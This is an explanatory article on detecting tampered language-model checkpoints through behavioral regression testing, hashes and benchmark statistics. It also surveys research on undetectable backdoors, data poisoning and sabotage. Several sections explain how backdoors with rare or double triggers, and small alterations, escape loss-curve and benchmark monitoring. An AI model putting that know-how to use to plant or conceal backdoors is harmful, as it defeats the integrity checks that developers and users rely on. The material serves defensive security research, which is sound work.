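# Behavioral regression testing as a check on tampered model checkpoints

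## Checkpoints, loss curves and the reasons for testing behavior

Behavioral regression testing is a way to check an AI model for tampering by running it and comparing its behavior with earlier results. The term comes from software engineering, where developers run a fixed set of tests on each new version of a program to catch anything that has got worse. A developer who suspects that someone has altered a saved model can run the suspect copy and a trusted copy on the same text and questions, and look for differences. AI developers already run tests like these to track training, so using them as a security check takes little extra work. How much tampering they would reveal is less clear, and depends heavily on the kind of alteration.

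### Weights and checkpoints

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The weights are the numbers that determine this computation. They start out random, and training adjusts them over hundreds of thousands of steps. At each step the training program runs the model on a batch of text, measures how well the model predicted each token, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve those predictions.

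A checkpoint is a very long list of unlabeled numbers, and nobody can tell how the model behaves by looking at them. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes a family of six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest has about 379 billion weights and takes up 758 gigabytes, or two bytes per weight.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, usually with whatever else the training program needs to resume. *LLMTailor* (2026), a paper on checkpointing software, lists the weights, the optimizer's state and other metadata as a checkpoint's contents. The optimizer is the part of the training program that calculates how far to move each weight, and common optimizers do this using running statistics they keep for every weight. Training cannot restart properly without these statistics, and according to *DataStates-LLM* (2026) they account for most of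 a checkpoint's size.

Developers save checkpoints mainly because hardware fails. When a machine crashes, they reload the latest copy and lose only the work done since. The K2 Team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, deleted most of the older ones, and kept a "milestone" roughly every 5,000 steps for evaluation. A scheduled job also copied completed checkpoints to Amazon's cloud storage. After training, the developer converts a final checkpoint into the form that users run. Software therefore writes, copies and reloads many files during a project, and any change to a file that the developer later reloads carries over into the model.

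### Loss, perplexity and benchmarks

The loss on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 there; a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the average loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

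and perplexity is the exponential of that average:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

Lower is better for both loss and perplexity. An average loss of 2.00 gives a perplexity of 7.39, which is about the uncertainty of a random choice among seven equally likely tokens. An average loss of 2.01 gives a perplexity of 7.46. A rise of 0.01 in the loss raises perplexity by about 1%, whatever the starting point.

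Loss and perplexity are both averaged over tokens, so tampering that affects only a few tokens may barely change them. Suppose an alteration adds 5 to the loss on one token in ten thousand, a drastic change on those tokens, and doesn't affect the others. The average loss rises by 0.0005, and perplexity rises from 7.389 to 7.393. Whether a test can detect a difference that small depends on its statistical power, the probability that it detects a real change of a given size.

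The loss curve records the loss over the course of training. The loss normally falls quickly at first and then slowly, with some jitter because each step uses a different batch of text. Its level depends on the text as well as on the model. Partway through training their largest model, the K2 developers switched to a new mixture of data and discarded the optimizer's state. The loss averaged 0.88 over the last 2,000 steps before the switch and 1.10 over the first 100 steps after it, although nobody had damaged the weights. Held-out perplexity avoids part of this problem because the developer computes it for each checkpoint on the same fixed body of text, which was not in the training data.

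Capability benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with scorable answers. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, GSM8K of school-level math problems, and GPQA Diamond of difficult science questions. Scores can rise or fall during ordinary training. Between the first and last stages of what *K2-Horizon* calls mid-training, the largest model rose from 70.7 to 84.9 on GPQA Diamond and from 89.1 to 89.5 on MMLU, but fell from 95.7 to 95.1 on GSM8K. Scores can also drop without a matching spike in the loss. Partway through the same phase, this happened to the 3.7-billion-weight model, which lost about 28 percentage points on a harder version of MMLU and about 15 on GSM8K. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint the developers tested.

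Developers log the training loss at every step but run benchmarks only occasionally. *K2-V2* (2025), on the same team's previous model, describes three signals that the developers tracked throughout the run: spikes in the loss, the size of the correction computed at each step (the gradient norm), and the overall size of the weights (the parameter norm). They rolled training back to an earlier checkpoint after wide spikes that crossed a preset threshold, because such spikes had sometimes hurt later performance on tasks.

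K2-Horizon's developers automated part of their loss monitoring. Every 30 minutes, a program checks the last 35 minutes of losses and restarts training from an earlier checkpoint if it finds ten consecutive steps with every loss above 0.97 and at least one above 1.2. A looser rule, with five steps and thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99, sends an alert. These thresholds are suited to catching unstable training, which is their purpose. A lasting rise in loss from 0.88 to 0.94 would trigger neither rule, although it would mean a perplexity about 6% higher. An engineer looking at the loss curve might well notice it.

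The measures also apply at different times. If someone alters a checkpoint and the developer then resumes training from it, the loss restarts at a different level from where it left off, and a large enough alteration shows as a jump in the curve. Once training has ended, it produces no more loss values to check, so the developer has to run the suspect copy on held-out text or benchmarks and compare the results with those of a reference checkpoint, a copy the developer trusts to be unaltered.

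### Where tampering can enter

The most direct way to tamper with a checkpoint is to edit the stored file. RAND's *Model Manipulation*, part of a guide to attacks on machine learning, lists ways an attacker could do this: insiders with access to development or deployment systems, stolen credentials, weak isolation between systems, compromised suppliers, and tampering while software packages the model. Files also pass between organizations. Google (2025) describes the usual chain, in which one team trains a large general model, another adapts it to a purpose, and a third builds it into an application, often with a public or internal repository in between. An attacker at any of these handovers could slightly change the weights or add components to the architecture that respond only to specific inputs.

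An attacker can also train a poisoned model separately and substitute it for the legitimate one, instead of editing the original file. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) call this a model swap in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Because the substitute has been properly trained, it can be just as capable as the model it replaces.

Tampering can happen before a checkpoint is saved, through the code or hardware that does the training. Someone might plant a bug that makes training less effective, or corrupt the arithmetic. Faulty hardware can also corrupt the arithmetic without an attacker. Engineers call this silent data corruption when the fault gives a wrong result without raising an error. In all these cases the weights are already wrong when the software saves them, so there is no clean version of the checkpoint to compare against.

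The remaining route is to poison the training data. Much of the text for pre-training, the first and longest phase, comes from public sources, so an outsider can publish poisoned documents and hope that a developer collects them. The attacker has little control over the outcome, since the documents may fail the developer's filters or have no effect. Data for the later phase, post-training, is mostly private, so poisoning it generally takes an insider, but an insider can study the filters and write examples to pass them. After either kind of poisoning, the saved file contains exactly the weights that the training program computed.

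Banerjee and Aarne regard poisoned data as the main threat and direct editing of weights as a lower priority because they think developers can easily detect direct editing. Their ranking therefore depends on that judgment being correct.

### Sabotage and subversion

Attackers may want different things from an altered model. Banerjee and Aarne separate sabotage, which makes a model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run, from subversion, which plants behavior that serves the attacker. A saboteur wants the victim to end up with a worse model, or to waste months finding out why it is worse. States might use sabotage for deterrence. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines a proposal in which states threaten to degrade their rivals' AI projects, covertly if need be. A subverter usually wants the model to stay good enough that people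 keep using it.

A subverted model might have a political slant that affects its answers on many subjects. It might also contain a backdoor, a planted behavior that appears only in response to a particular input, called the trigger. For example, a coding model could write sound code for everyone except users whose files contain a certain phrase. Banerjee and Aarne also describe "secret loyalties", in which a future model would work toward an attacker's goals in many situations without a trigger. They think current models aren't capable of this.

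For testing, the breadth of an alteration matters more than its motive. Broad degradation lowers performance on most inputs, while a targeted change affects only chosen facts, subjects or inputs and leaves the rest roughly as it was. Sabotage tends to be broad and subversion targeted, but a political slant can show up across a wide range of questions, and a saboteur could spoil a single valuable skill. NIST (2025), the US standards institute's classification of attacks on machine learning, lists availability poisoning, which damages a model generally, separately from targeted and backdoor poisoning.

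Researchers who study backdoors usually report two numbers. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs without a trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered or targeted inputs on which the altered model gives the attacker's chosen output. When both are high, the backdoor works without lowering ordinary test scores.

### What a hash can settle

Computer security has an older and stricter check for altered files, the cryptographic hash. This is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents, and changing even one bit of the file changes the fingerprint. A developer can hash a checkpoint when saving it, keep the hash somewhere an attacker cannot reach, and later hash the file again to check whether it has changed. If the two hashes match, the file is, for all practical purposes, the same bit for bit.

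A digital signature ties the hash to whoever vouched for the file and lets the recipient verify that nobody tampered with it on the way (*Sentry*, 2025). NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalog since March 2025, according to the company's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Google recommends checking signatures when a model is uploaded, deployed, or used as the starting point for more training. Checking a file against a trusted hash detects an edit in storage or a model swap far better than any behavioral test, because the hash reveals a change to even one weight out of hundreds of billions, including a change with no effect on behavior.

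A hash check can detect tampering only if a trusted hash was made before the tampering. Google makes its guarantee conditional on uncompromised training infrastructure. If an attacker has poisoned the data or altered the training code, the developer will hash the tampered weights and sign the hash in good faith, and every later check will match. In an earlier post, Google (2023) wrote that signing discourages the operators of model repositories from swapping models but "cannot answer every question".

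Hashes also don't show how similar two checkpoints are. Two checkpoints 250 steps apart in an honest run have slightly different weights but unrelated hashes, and the same is true of an honest checkpoint and a sabotaged one. Banerjee and Aarne consider it much harder to verify a model during training than after deployment because the weights keep changing, which leaves no stable reference hash. They see promise in training runs that an auditor could repeat exactly. Ordinary training does not give identical results each time, and without an exact repeat it is hard to rule out tampering.

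Developers also make legitimate changes to weights outside of training. The K2 developers began mid-training of their largest model from an average of four checkpoints saved 1,500 steps apart, a set of weights that no training step had produced. Later they trained separate versions for five areas of work and merged them into one. They also released 23 quantized builds, which store the weights at lower precision to save memory. The *LLMTailor* software assembles a working checkpoint from layers of several others. Each of these operations produces a new file with a new hash. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that every such transformation requires a new hash and signature, and that with the usual methods this takes longer as models grow toward a terabyte and beyond.

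If a conversion gives identical output each time, a developer can check a converted checkpoint for tampering by repeating the conversion from the trusted original and comparing the two results. This requires the original, the exact version of the conversion software, and confidence in both.

A matching hash does not guarantee that the whole system is unchanged. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) notes that the software that loads a model file can change while the file stays identical, and proposes recording the versions of important software packages alongside the hash.

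This leaves three awkward cases: a checkpoint with no recorded hash, a copy that has been trained further or converted, and weights that someone may have corrupted before anyone first hashed them. In all three, a developer can still run the model.

### The claim that ordinary monitoring is enough for crude attacks

Banerjee and Aarne are fairly confident about what running the model will reveal, most specifically for weight noising, in which an attacker adds random perturbations to the weights. They write that this causes sharp increases in the loss that are "immediately apparent" when compared with the logged checkpoints and their loss curves. They reason that because developers routinely save checkpoints and record each one's loss on validation text (text kept out of training), a sudden rise would stand out from the expected curve. They think another crude attack, setting many weights to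 zero, is also easy to find because the zeros are visible in the file.

They extend the argument to sabotage in general, which they call relatively straightforward to detect through performance monitoring and capability benchmarks. A saboteur aims to lower the capabilities that the benchmarks measure. They also expect evaluators to find a systematic political slant without much trouble by asking the model many questions on sensitive subjects, because the slant appears consistently.

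Banerjee and Aarne write that a backdoor can lie dormant throughout an evaluation and activate only under certain conditions of use. To keep a tester from setting it off by accident, an attacker could require two triggers at once, one of them a phrase unlikely to occur in any laboratory's tests. They conclude that tests of outputs alone are unlikely to uncover backdoors or secret loyalties, and they want developers to examine the model's internal workings as well. They still recommend automated tests of both kinds at every checkpoint.

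In an earlier solo essay, Banerjee had some reservations about the optimistic part of this. Developers may have the information to detect an attack but not look for one, and he would not be surprised if those in a hurry skipped the checks. He also wrote that some attacks might hurt a model's performance in real use but not its benchmark scores, and that a drop in a benchmark score may reveal little about its cause.

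MIRI considers the problem from the attacker's side and reaches a similar but more cautious view. It argues that developers track performance so closely during pre-training that interference is "plausibly noticeable" long before training is complete. Even if developers do not notice at once, they can return to the last good checkpoint and lose only some progress. RAND warns that modified weights can cause silent misbehavior that is hard to detect. These views may conflict less than they appear to, because RAND has in mind an attacker who embeds a malicious function in the model, while Banerjee and Aarne's confident statement about loss curves concerns random noise. They base that statement on developers' record-keeping and do not give a figure for how much noise would visibly raise the loss.

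## What a finite set of tests can detect in principle

A developer who tests a suspect checkpoint has to decide whether its results differ from those expected from a reference by more than ordinary variation would explain. The amount of ordinary variation depends on which reference the developer has, and the smaller it is, the smaller the alteration a test can reveal.

### Choosing a reference

The most sensitive comparison is between a checkpoint's current test results and its results from when the developer saved it. If nobody has altered the weights since, the two sets of results should agree apart from small rounding differences. This comparison suits a file that has been in storage or passed between organizations. The developer needs either the earlier results or a reference checkpoint to run again.

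Often the only earlier results to compare against come from the previous checkpoint in the run. Training has changed the weights since then, so the developer has to know how much difference is normal. A temporary drop in scores, like the one during K2-Horizon's training, could easily be mistaken for tampering. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, warns that a short stretch of training can add more noise than signal to a score.

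If training may have been corrupt from the start, the run contains no checkpoint known to be clean, and the developer would need a separate training run for comparison. Even fault-free repeats of the same run differ. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that such repeats on two small models ended with losses up to about 0.0005 apart. A run from different random starting weights would presumably vary more, and for a large model a second run costs as much as the first.

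Without a reference for comparison, the developer can still recognize behavior that is wrong in itself, such as writing insecure code, but not a small loss of ability. If the model scores 78%, the developer can't tell from that score that it would have scored 80% without tampering.

### Comparing outputs exactly

A computer that performs the same operations in the same order gets the same answer down to the last bit. If a developer can recreate the original conditions, with the same hardware, the same software and the same inputs grouped into the same batches, an unaltered checkpoint will produce exactly the same probabilities as before. Any difference, even on one input, then shows without statistical analysis that something has changed.

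Benchmark scores discard most of this information. Suppose an alteration lowers the probability of the right answer to a multiple-choice question from 0.80 to 0.79. The model still chooses that answer, so the score stays the same. An alteration could shift the probabilities this way on every question without changing the score, whereas an exact comparison of the probabilities would reveal it on the first question.

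Exact repetition is hard to achieve in practice. Computers round the result of each arithmetic step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on the hardware, the software and the other requests the machine is processing. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, measured the effect on Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They ran the same command twice on 25,282 benchmark questions, using settings that should in theory give identical answers, and 1.31% of the answers switched between right and wrong. Changing the serving software, using one processor instead of eight, or using another type of processor changed between 2.4% and 2.8% of the answers. Overall accuracy moved by no more than 0.14 points in any of these cases.

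When a rerun does not reproduce a model's answers exactly, a developer can count the changed answers instead. In the same experiments, a lower-precision version of the model scored within 0.04 points of the original, but 8.7% of its answers had changed between right and wrong, compared with 1.3% in a plain rerun. The higher rate suggests that the weights differ, which is what a tampering check needs to detect. Kübler and colleagues advise against using changed answers to judge a model's quality, because harmless hardware differences cause them too. For the same reason, the tampering check works only if the hardware and software stay the same. It also cannot distinguish tampering from a legitimate conversion.

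A developer who has the file and a trusted hash can more simply check whether the file has changed by comparing hashes. Comparing outputs is more useful when the developer cannot read the file, for instance because another company runs the model on its own servers.

### How small a drop a benchmark can detect

A benchmark score is uncertain because another set of equally good questions would have given a somewhat different result. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide from Anthropic, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. If a model answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the chance error) is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 1000}$, or about 1.3 percentage points.

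By convention, researchers set a test to give a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and want it to have a statistical power of at least 80%. In Miller's framework, the smallest true difference that meets both conditions is

$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{v}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of questions and $v$ is the variance, from question to question, of the difference between the two models' scores. The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

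If the two checkpoints answer separate sets of questions, their variances add, so $v = 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32$. With 1,000 questions the formula gives 0.050, or 5 points. The test would detect a true drop of 2 points only about one time in five. Much the same limit applies if the developer kept only the old score and not the individual answers.

Giving both checkpoints the same questions makes the test much more sensitive, because a question that is hard for one copy is usually hard for the other. If one copy is right and the other wrong on 4% of the questions, or 40 out of 1,000, $v$ is about 0.04 and the detectable drop falls to about 1.8 points. A drop of that size means that the suspect copy gets 29 of those 40 questions wrong and 11 right. If neither copy were better, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split of 29 to 11 would be very unlikely. Quinn McNemar described this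 kind of test in 1947, and Kübler and colleagues use a version of it.

The other 960 questions add nothing to the test. Kübler and colleagues therefore suggest dropping questions whose result rarely changes. On a benchmark of 12,032 questions, they found 5,604 that the model either always passed or always failed in ten runs with some randomness added. Dropping these saves time when the developer is looking for general damage. It seems a bad idea when looking for tampering, because a targeted change could affect exactly the questions that a clean model always gets right, and a new failure on one of them would be especially suspicious.

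Whether 4% is realistic depends on how the model produces its answers. It is somewhat above what Kübler and colleagues saw between unaltered copies, but they had turned off random sampling. Models often choose their words partly at random, so the same model may pass a question once and fail it the next time. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, with one answer per question, $v$ is usually close to the accuracy times one minus the accuracy. Here that is 0.16, which gives a detectable drop of 3.5 points. The pairs were mostly different models, so the detectable drop should be somewhat smaller for two copies of one model.

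Asking each question several times and averaging the results removes much of this randomness. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest detectable difference between two typical models is about 11 points if they are treated as independent. According to Wang, using the same questions for both models and averaging reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. These figures are for significance at the 5% level and don't include the allowance for 80% power. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

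Averaging cannot remove the uncertainty due to the choice of questions. This uncertainty matters if the developer wants to know whether the suspect copy is worse in general. It matters less for detecting tampering, since a difference on the chosen questions that is too large to be sampling noise shows that the two copies differ.

Related questions can make a test look more precise than it is. DROP, a reading benchmark, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may fail every question about it. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error of a DROP score roughly tripled.

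A test with enough questions can detect quite small drops. Kübler and colleagues found a drop of 0.79 points when they reduced the precision of some intermediate calculations in the 8-billion-weight model. Chance alone would produce a result at least that large about twice in 100,000 tests. They also report detecting a drop of 0.29 points in a 70-billion-weight model on 20,282 questions, but the evidence for it is weak. Their three statistical tests gave probabilities of 2.5%, 4.6% and 7.6%, and they counted the drop as real because at least one was below 5%. Their formula for power implies that the most sensitive of the three would miss a drop of that size about one time in three.

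### False alarms from many benchmarks

A developer who runs more benchmarks covers more abilities but also gets more false alarms. With 200 benchmarks, each tested at the 5% level, an unaltered checkpoint will fail about ten on average. If the benchmarks are independent, the chance of no false alarms is about 1 in 30,000. Repeating the whole set at every saved checkpoint multiplies the false alarms.

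The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 200 benchmarks is tested at the 0.025% significance level. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but each benchmark can detect only larger drops. The table gives the smallest true drop, in percentage points, that a test would detect 80% of the time for a model with about 80% accuracy.

| Comparison | 1,000 questions | 10,000 questions | 1,000 questions, one of 200 benchmarks |
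|---|---|---|---|
| Separate questions, or only the old score | 5.0 | 1.6 | 8.1 |
| Same questions, Wang's estimate of the variance | 3.5 | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| Same questions, disagreement on 4% | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.8 |

The developer can also pool all the questions into one large test. With 200 benchmarks of 1,000 questions each and 4% disagreement, a pooled test can detect a general drop of about 0.13 points. But it would probably miss a 10-point loss on a single benchmark, which lowers the pooled score by only 0.05 points. A separate test of that benchmark would show the loss clearly, even after the correction. In simulations, Kübler and colleagues likewise found that pooling worked best when the damage was spread across tasks, and that looking for the largest single drop worked best when only one task was damaged. They recommend running both, along with a third test that falls between them, and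 accepting a false-alarm rate of up to 15%.

A real drop in accuracy can have a cause other than tampering. When Kübler and colleagues tested a compressed version of the 70-billion-weight model, its accuracy fell from 57% to 18%. A spot check of the same file with different software showed a much smaller drop, so they suspect a bug in the program serving the model.

### Narrow changes and rare triggers

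If an alteration raises the loss by 5 on only one token in a million, the average loss rises by 0.000005, about a hundredth of the gap that Xia and colleagues found between fault-free repeats of a training run. Comparing against the same checkpoint would be better, but if rounding randomly shifts the loss on each token by about 0.01, the developer would still need some 31 million tokens of text to detect the change in the average with 80% power.

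The loss would rise by 5 on about 31 of those 31 million tokens, which is 500 times the typical rounding difference. A developer who listed the tokens with the largest changes would find them immediately. Comparing losses on individual tokens is therefore far more sensitive than comparing perplexity, provided the text contains at least one affected token. A sample of one million tokens has a 37% chance of containing none.

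The same arithmetic applies to backdoors. If a trigger appears in a fraction $q$ of prompts, the chance of meeting it at least once in $n$ random prompts is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If a trigger appears in one prompt per million, a test of 100,000 random prompts has about a 9.5% chance of including it. Raising that chance to 95% takes about three million prompts. An attacker can easily choose a much rarer trigger. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{25}$ five-token sequences, and random testing would almost certainly never include one picked in advance. The trigger's rarity hardly hinders the attacker, who knows what it is and can type it at any time.

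A test set that includes the trigger can still miss the tampering if nobody notices the result. One wrong answer among 100,000 lowers accuracy by only 0.001 percentage points. To catch it, a tester would have to read the answer and notice something wrong, or compare it with a reference checkpoint's answer.

When a model passes every test, a statistical rule of thumb called the rule of three gives an upper limit on its failure rate. If a model fails on a fraction $p$ of prompts, the chance that $n$ random prompts produce no failure is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so after $n$ prompts without a failure the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $3/n$. For 100,000 prompts, the limit is about 1 in 33,000. At that rate, a service handling 100 million prompts a day would fail about 3,000 times a day.

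The rule assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of the prompts the model will receive in use, and that the tester recognizes every failure. An attacker who knows the trigger breaks the first assumption, because the failure rate could be close to 100% on the attacker's prompts even if it is one in a billion on ordinary ones.

### Backdoors that no efficient tester can find

Testers can concentrate on subjects an attacker might care about, or use each answer to decide what to try next, instead of choosing prompts at random. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that for some backdoors, no practical strategy of this kind will detect them.

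Their theorem applies to classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and to similar models that output a single number, regardless of how the original model was produced. An attacker can backdoor the model so that a tester who can query both versions as often as they like has practically no chance of finding even one input on which they differ. The only restriction is that the tester's computing time can grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Someone with the attacker's secret key can make a small change to any input and get whatever output they want. In the paper's example, a bank buys a model that approves or rejects loans, and the seller charges applicants for small edits to their profiles that guarantee approval.

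The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they do, but much of modern cryptography would be insecure without them, including the digital signatures that companies use to protect model files.

The tester in the theorem can learn much more about a model than one who watches a loss curve or benchmark scores. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker tester who sees only averages over the data, such as the expected loss. Training loss, held-out perplexity and benchmark accuracy are all such averages, so they cannot reveal a backdoor that an efficient tester cannot detect even with unlimited queries. Comparing outputs exactly does not help either, because the outputs are identical on every input the tester can find. Examples of triggered inputs would prove that the backdoor exists but would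 not help the tester produce new ones.

Further training may not remove such a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker can rebuild any neural network so that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves its weights unchanged. However, a developer who resumed training from such a checkpoint would notice that the loss had stopped improving.

The theorem does not cover testers who can read the weights. According to the paper, they might see that the model contains a backdoor, but even then they could not work out a trigger. A separate result does cover these testers, but only for two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer. The attacker runs the normal training procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses. No efficient tester can then distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights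 and training data. This result relies on more specific assumptions. For one kind of network, it assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, and for the other, that it is hard to find a sparse pattern hidden in random data.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* why this proof is difficult to extend to ordinary models. It needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, which gives a clear standard for what an honest model looks like, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of weights after ordinary training.

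Several groups have nevertheless tried to extend the result. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved a version for networks with many layers, in which even unlimited computing power gives a tester little help. The first layer must consist of random numbers that training never changes, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Developers normally train every layer of a language model, so the result does not directly apply to language models. The backdoor is also unusual because it lets the attacker find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly the same, which could help to get a forbidden item past a filter.

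Bogdanov and colleagues also criticize the part of the 2022 result that covers testers who can read the weights. They say that in the version based on lattice problems, someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as the attacker's do, so the backdoor gives the attacker no advantage even if it is undetectable.

Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, applied the idea to two modern types of image classifier, ResNet18 and the Vision Transformer. They altered the final layer of trained models so that a trigger would make the model mistake one chosen category for another. The trigger worked on 85% to 100% of the images it was added to, depending on the dataset. They conjecture, but have not proved, that no practical test of the weights can detect the change. They also assume that the tester has no clean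 model to compare with. They call the drop in accuracy on clean images negligible. It was often a percentage point or less, but on one set of medical images accuracy fell 9 points, from 93% to 84%, which a developer who had kept the earlier score would easily notice.

The proofs about reading weights concern a tester who must judge whether a model looks honestly trained. But a developer with a trusted copy of the same checkpoint can detect any edit by comparing the two files. Eggen and colleagues make a related objection, that the proof by Choudhary and colleagues for trained image classifiers compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original that has random noise added, rather than the original itself. These results are therefore most worrying when the tampering happened before anyone made a trusted copy. The theorem about queries, however, holds even when the tester can query the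 clean original.

The theory is less complete for language models. According to Eggen and colleagues, a 2024 paper by Draguns and others describes a language model backdoor that efficient testers cannot trigger even if they can read the weights, though they may be able to see that something is there. Kalavasis and others prove full undetectability, and their proof extends to language models. However, it depends on a method of scrambling programs that Bogdanov and colleagues consider far from practical, and it requires the honest models to contain scrambled programs too.

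### Replies to the theorem

The theorem shows that such backdoors can exist, but not that real attackers use them or that every way of tampering with a model could produce one. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that one common method, adding examples to the training data, cannot produce such a backdoor if the attacker's secret rule for recognizing a trigger affects only the labels (the responses the model learns to give).

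If training on those examples teaches the model the secret rule, a defender with the same number of labeled examples could run the same training procedure and learn the rule too. So a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to install. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker and the defender both succeeded with a simple secret rule as the number of examples grew, but neither did better than chance with a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem.

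This result is of limited help to a tester because the defender needs a representative set of triggered inputs, which someone testing a suspect checkpoint lacks. The proof is also about recovering the rule, which is a different task from detecting that a backdoor exists. It does not apply to attackers who edit the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers used in training, so the 2022 theorem still holds for a checkpoint that someone may have altered in storage.

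Another reply is that a developer may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes any germs without the need to detect them first. Their methods replace the model's output on a given input with one computed from its outputs on other, randomly chosen inputs. The attacker cannot have corrupted many of those outputs without lowering the model's average accuracy, which an ordinary test would reveal.

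To work out one answer from others, the defender must know something about how correct answers are related. The proofs cover cases where the correct answers nearly follow a linear function, a polynomial or certain other simple patterns. There is no reason to think that good answers to questions in ordinary language follow such patterns. The paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that similar methods might one day work for real models. The 2022 paper had proposed a simpler defense, averaging the model's outputs over slightly altered versions of each input. This defense fails if the attacker knows how large the alterations are and designs the trigger to withstand them.

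A developer could also check each input as it arrives instead of looking for the backdoor in advance. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker chooses a model, receives a randomly chosen trigger, and alters the model so that it behaves differently on that trigger but on very few other inputs. The defender then sees either the altered model with the trigger or the original model with a random input, and has to say which.

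If the altered model is wrong on very few inputs, random tests will probably miss the errors. But its answers to those tests will be nearly all correct, so the defender can use them to predict what the answer to the suspicious input should be. With unlimited computing power, the defender almost always wins if the errors are rare enough, and how rare they must be depends on the type of model. With realistic computing power, the defender can win whenever models of that type are easy to learn from examples. But Christiano and colleagues also show that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defense works for every program of moderate size. Large neural networks can represent such programs, so the method has no general guarantee for them, though networks from ordinary training may be easier to defend.

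## Experiments with hardware faults during training

Silent data corruption (a hardware fault that raises no error) during training changes the resulting weights, and researchers can check whether the loss curve reveals the change. These faults are accidental, not designed to escape notice. They also affect training computations rather than saved files, so they most closely resemble tampering that corrupts a checkpoint before the software saves it. They still provide the best controlled evidence on loss curves, because researchers can run the same training with and without a fault and compare the two runs step by step.

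If random hardware faults can alter weights without disturbing the loss, a careful attacker, who can choose where and when to interfere, can presumably do the same. But a fault that causes an obvious spike in the loss doesn't prove that a deliberate change would also cause one. Hardware faults are common enough in large training runs that companies build detectors for them, and *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, by Lei, Zheng and colleagues, describes one of these.

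Each training step has a forward pass, which computes the loss on a batch of text, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient. The gradient contains one number per weight, indicating which way to move that weight to reduce the loss. A fault in the forward pass can disturb the loss immediately, but a fault in the backward pass corrupts the weights first, so it can affect the loss only from the next step onward.

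### Faulty machines from a data center

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained models on 15 faulty machines that had failed a cloud provider's stress tests. They paired each one with a healthy machine and gave both the same model, data and settings. To rule out rounding differences, they used a compiler that fixes the order of every operation, and they confirmed that healthy machines then produced identical results. Any difference between paired machines therefore came from the fault.

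They first compared individual computations inside the model. After each comparison they overwrote the faulty machine's numbers with the healthy machine's, so that errors could not build up. Three of the 15 machines made no errors in this test. The worst machine, Node 11, got 2.9% of the numbers output by its forward attention computations wrong, but on 11 machines the share was below one in 100,000. The errors came in bursts, and some wrong values were off by more than a hundred times their correct size.

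Next they compared the gradients from single steps, copying the healthy machine's weights to the faulty one after each step. The model had the same design as Meta's Llama 3 8B. In the worst step on the worst machine, the error in the gradient was 5.1% as large as the true gradient. On 12 of the 15 machines, the error never reached 2%.

In the final experiment, both machines in each pair trained for 2,500 steps without correction. Their loss curves were nearly identical and had no spikes, while their weights moved steadily apart. Node 13 made no errors for the first 450 steps, and its weights matched the healthy machine's exactly. The weights then began to diverge quickly, with no sign of it in the loss. Node 10 corrupted its computations throughout the tests, yet its loss curve also matched the healthy machine's.

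On most of the faulty machines, the weights drifted from those of their partners at similar rates, even though some machines made errors millions of times more often than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that a fault only shifts training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss surface (how the loss varies with the weights) then drives the two paths apart. The distance between two sets of weights is therefore a poor measure of how much corruption occurred.

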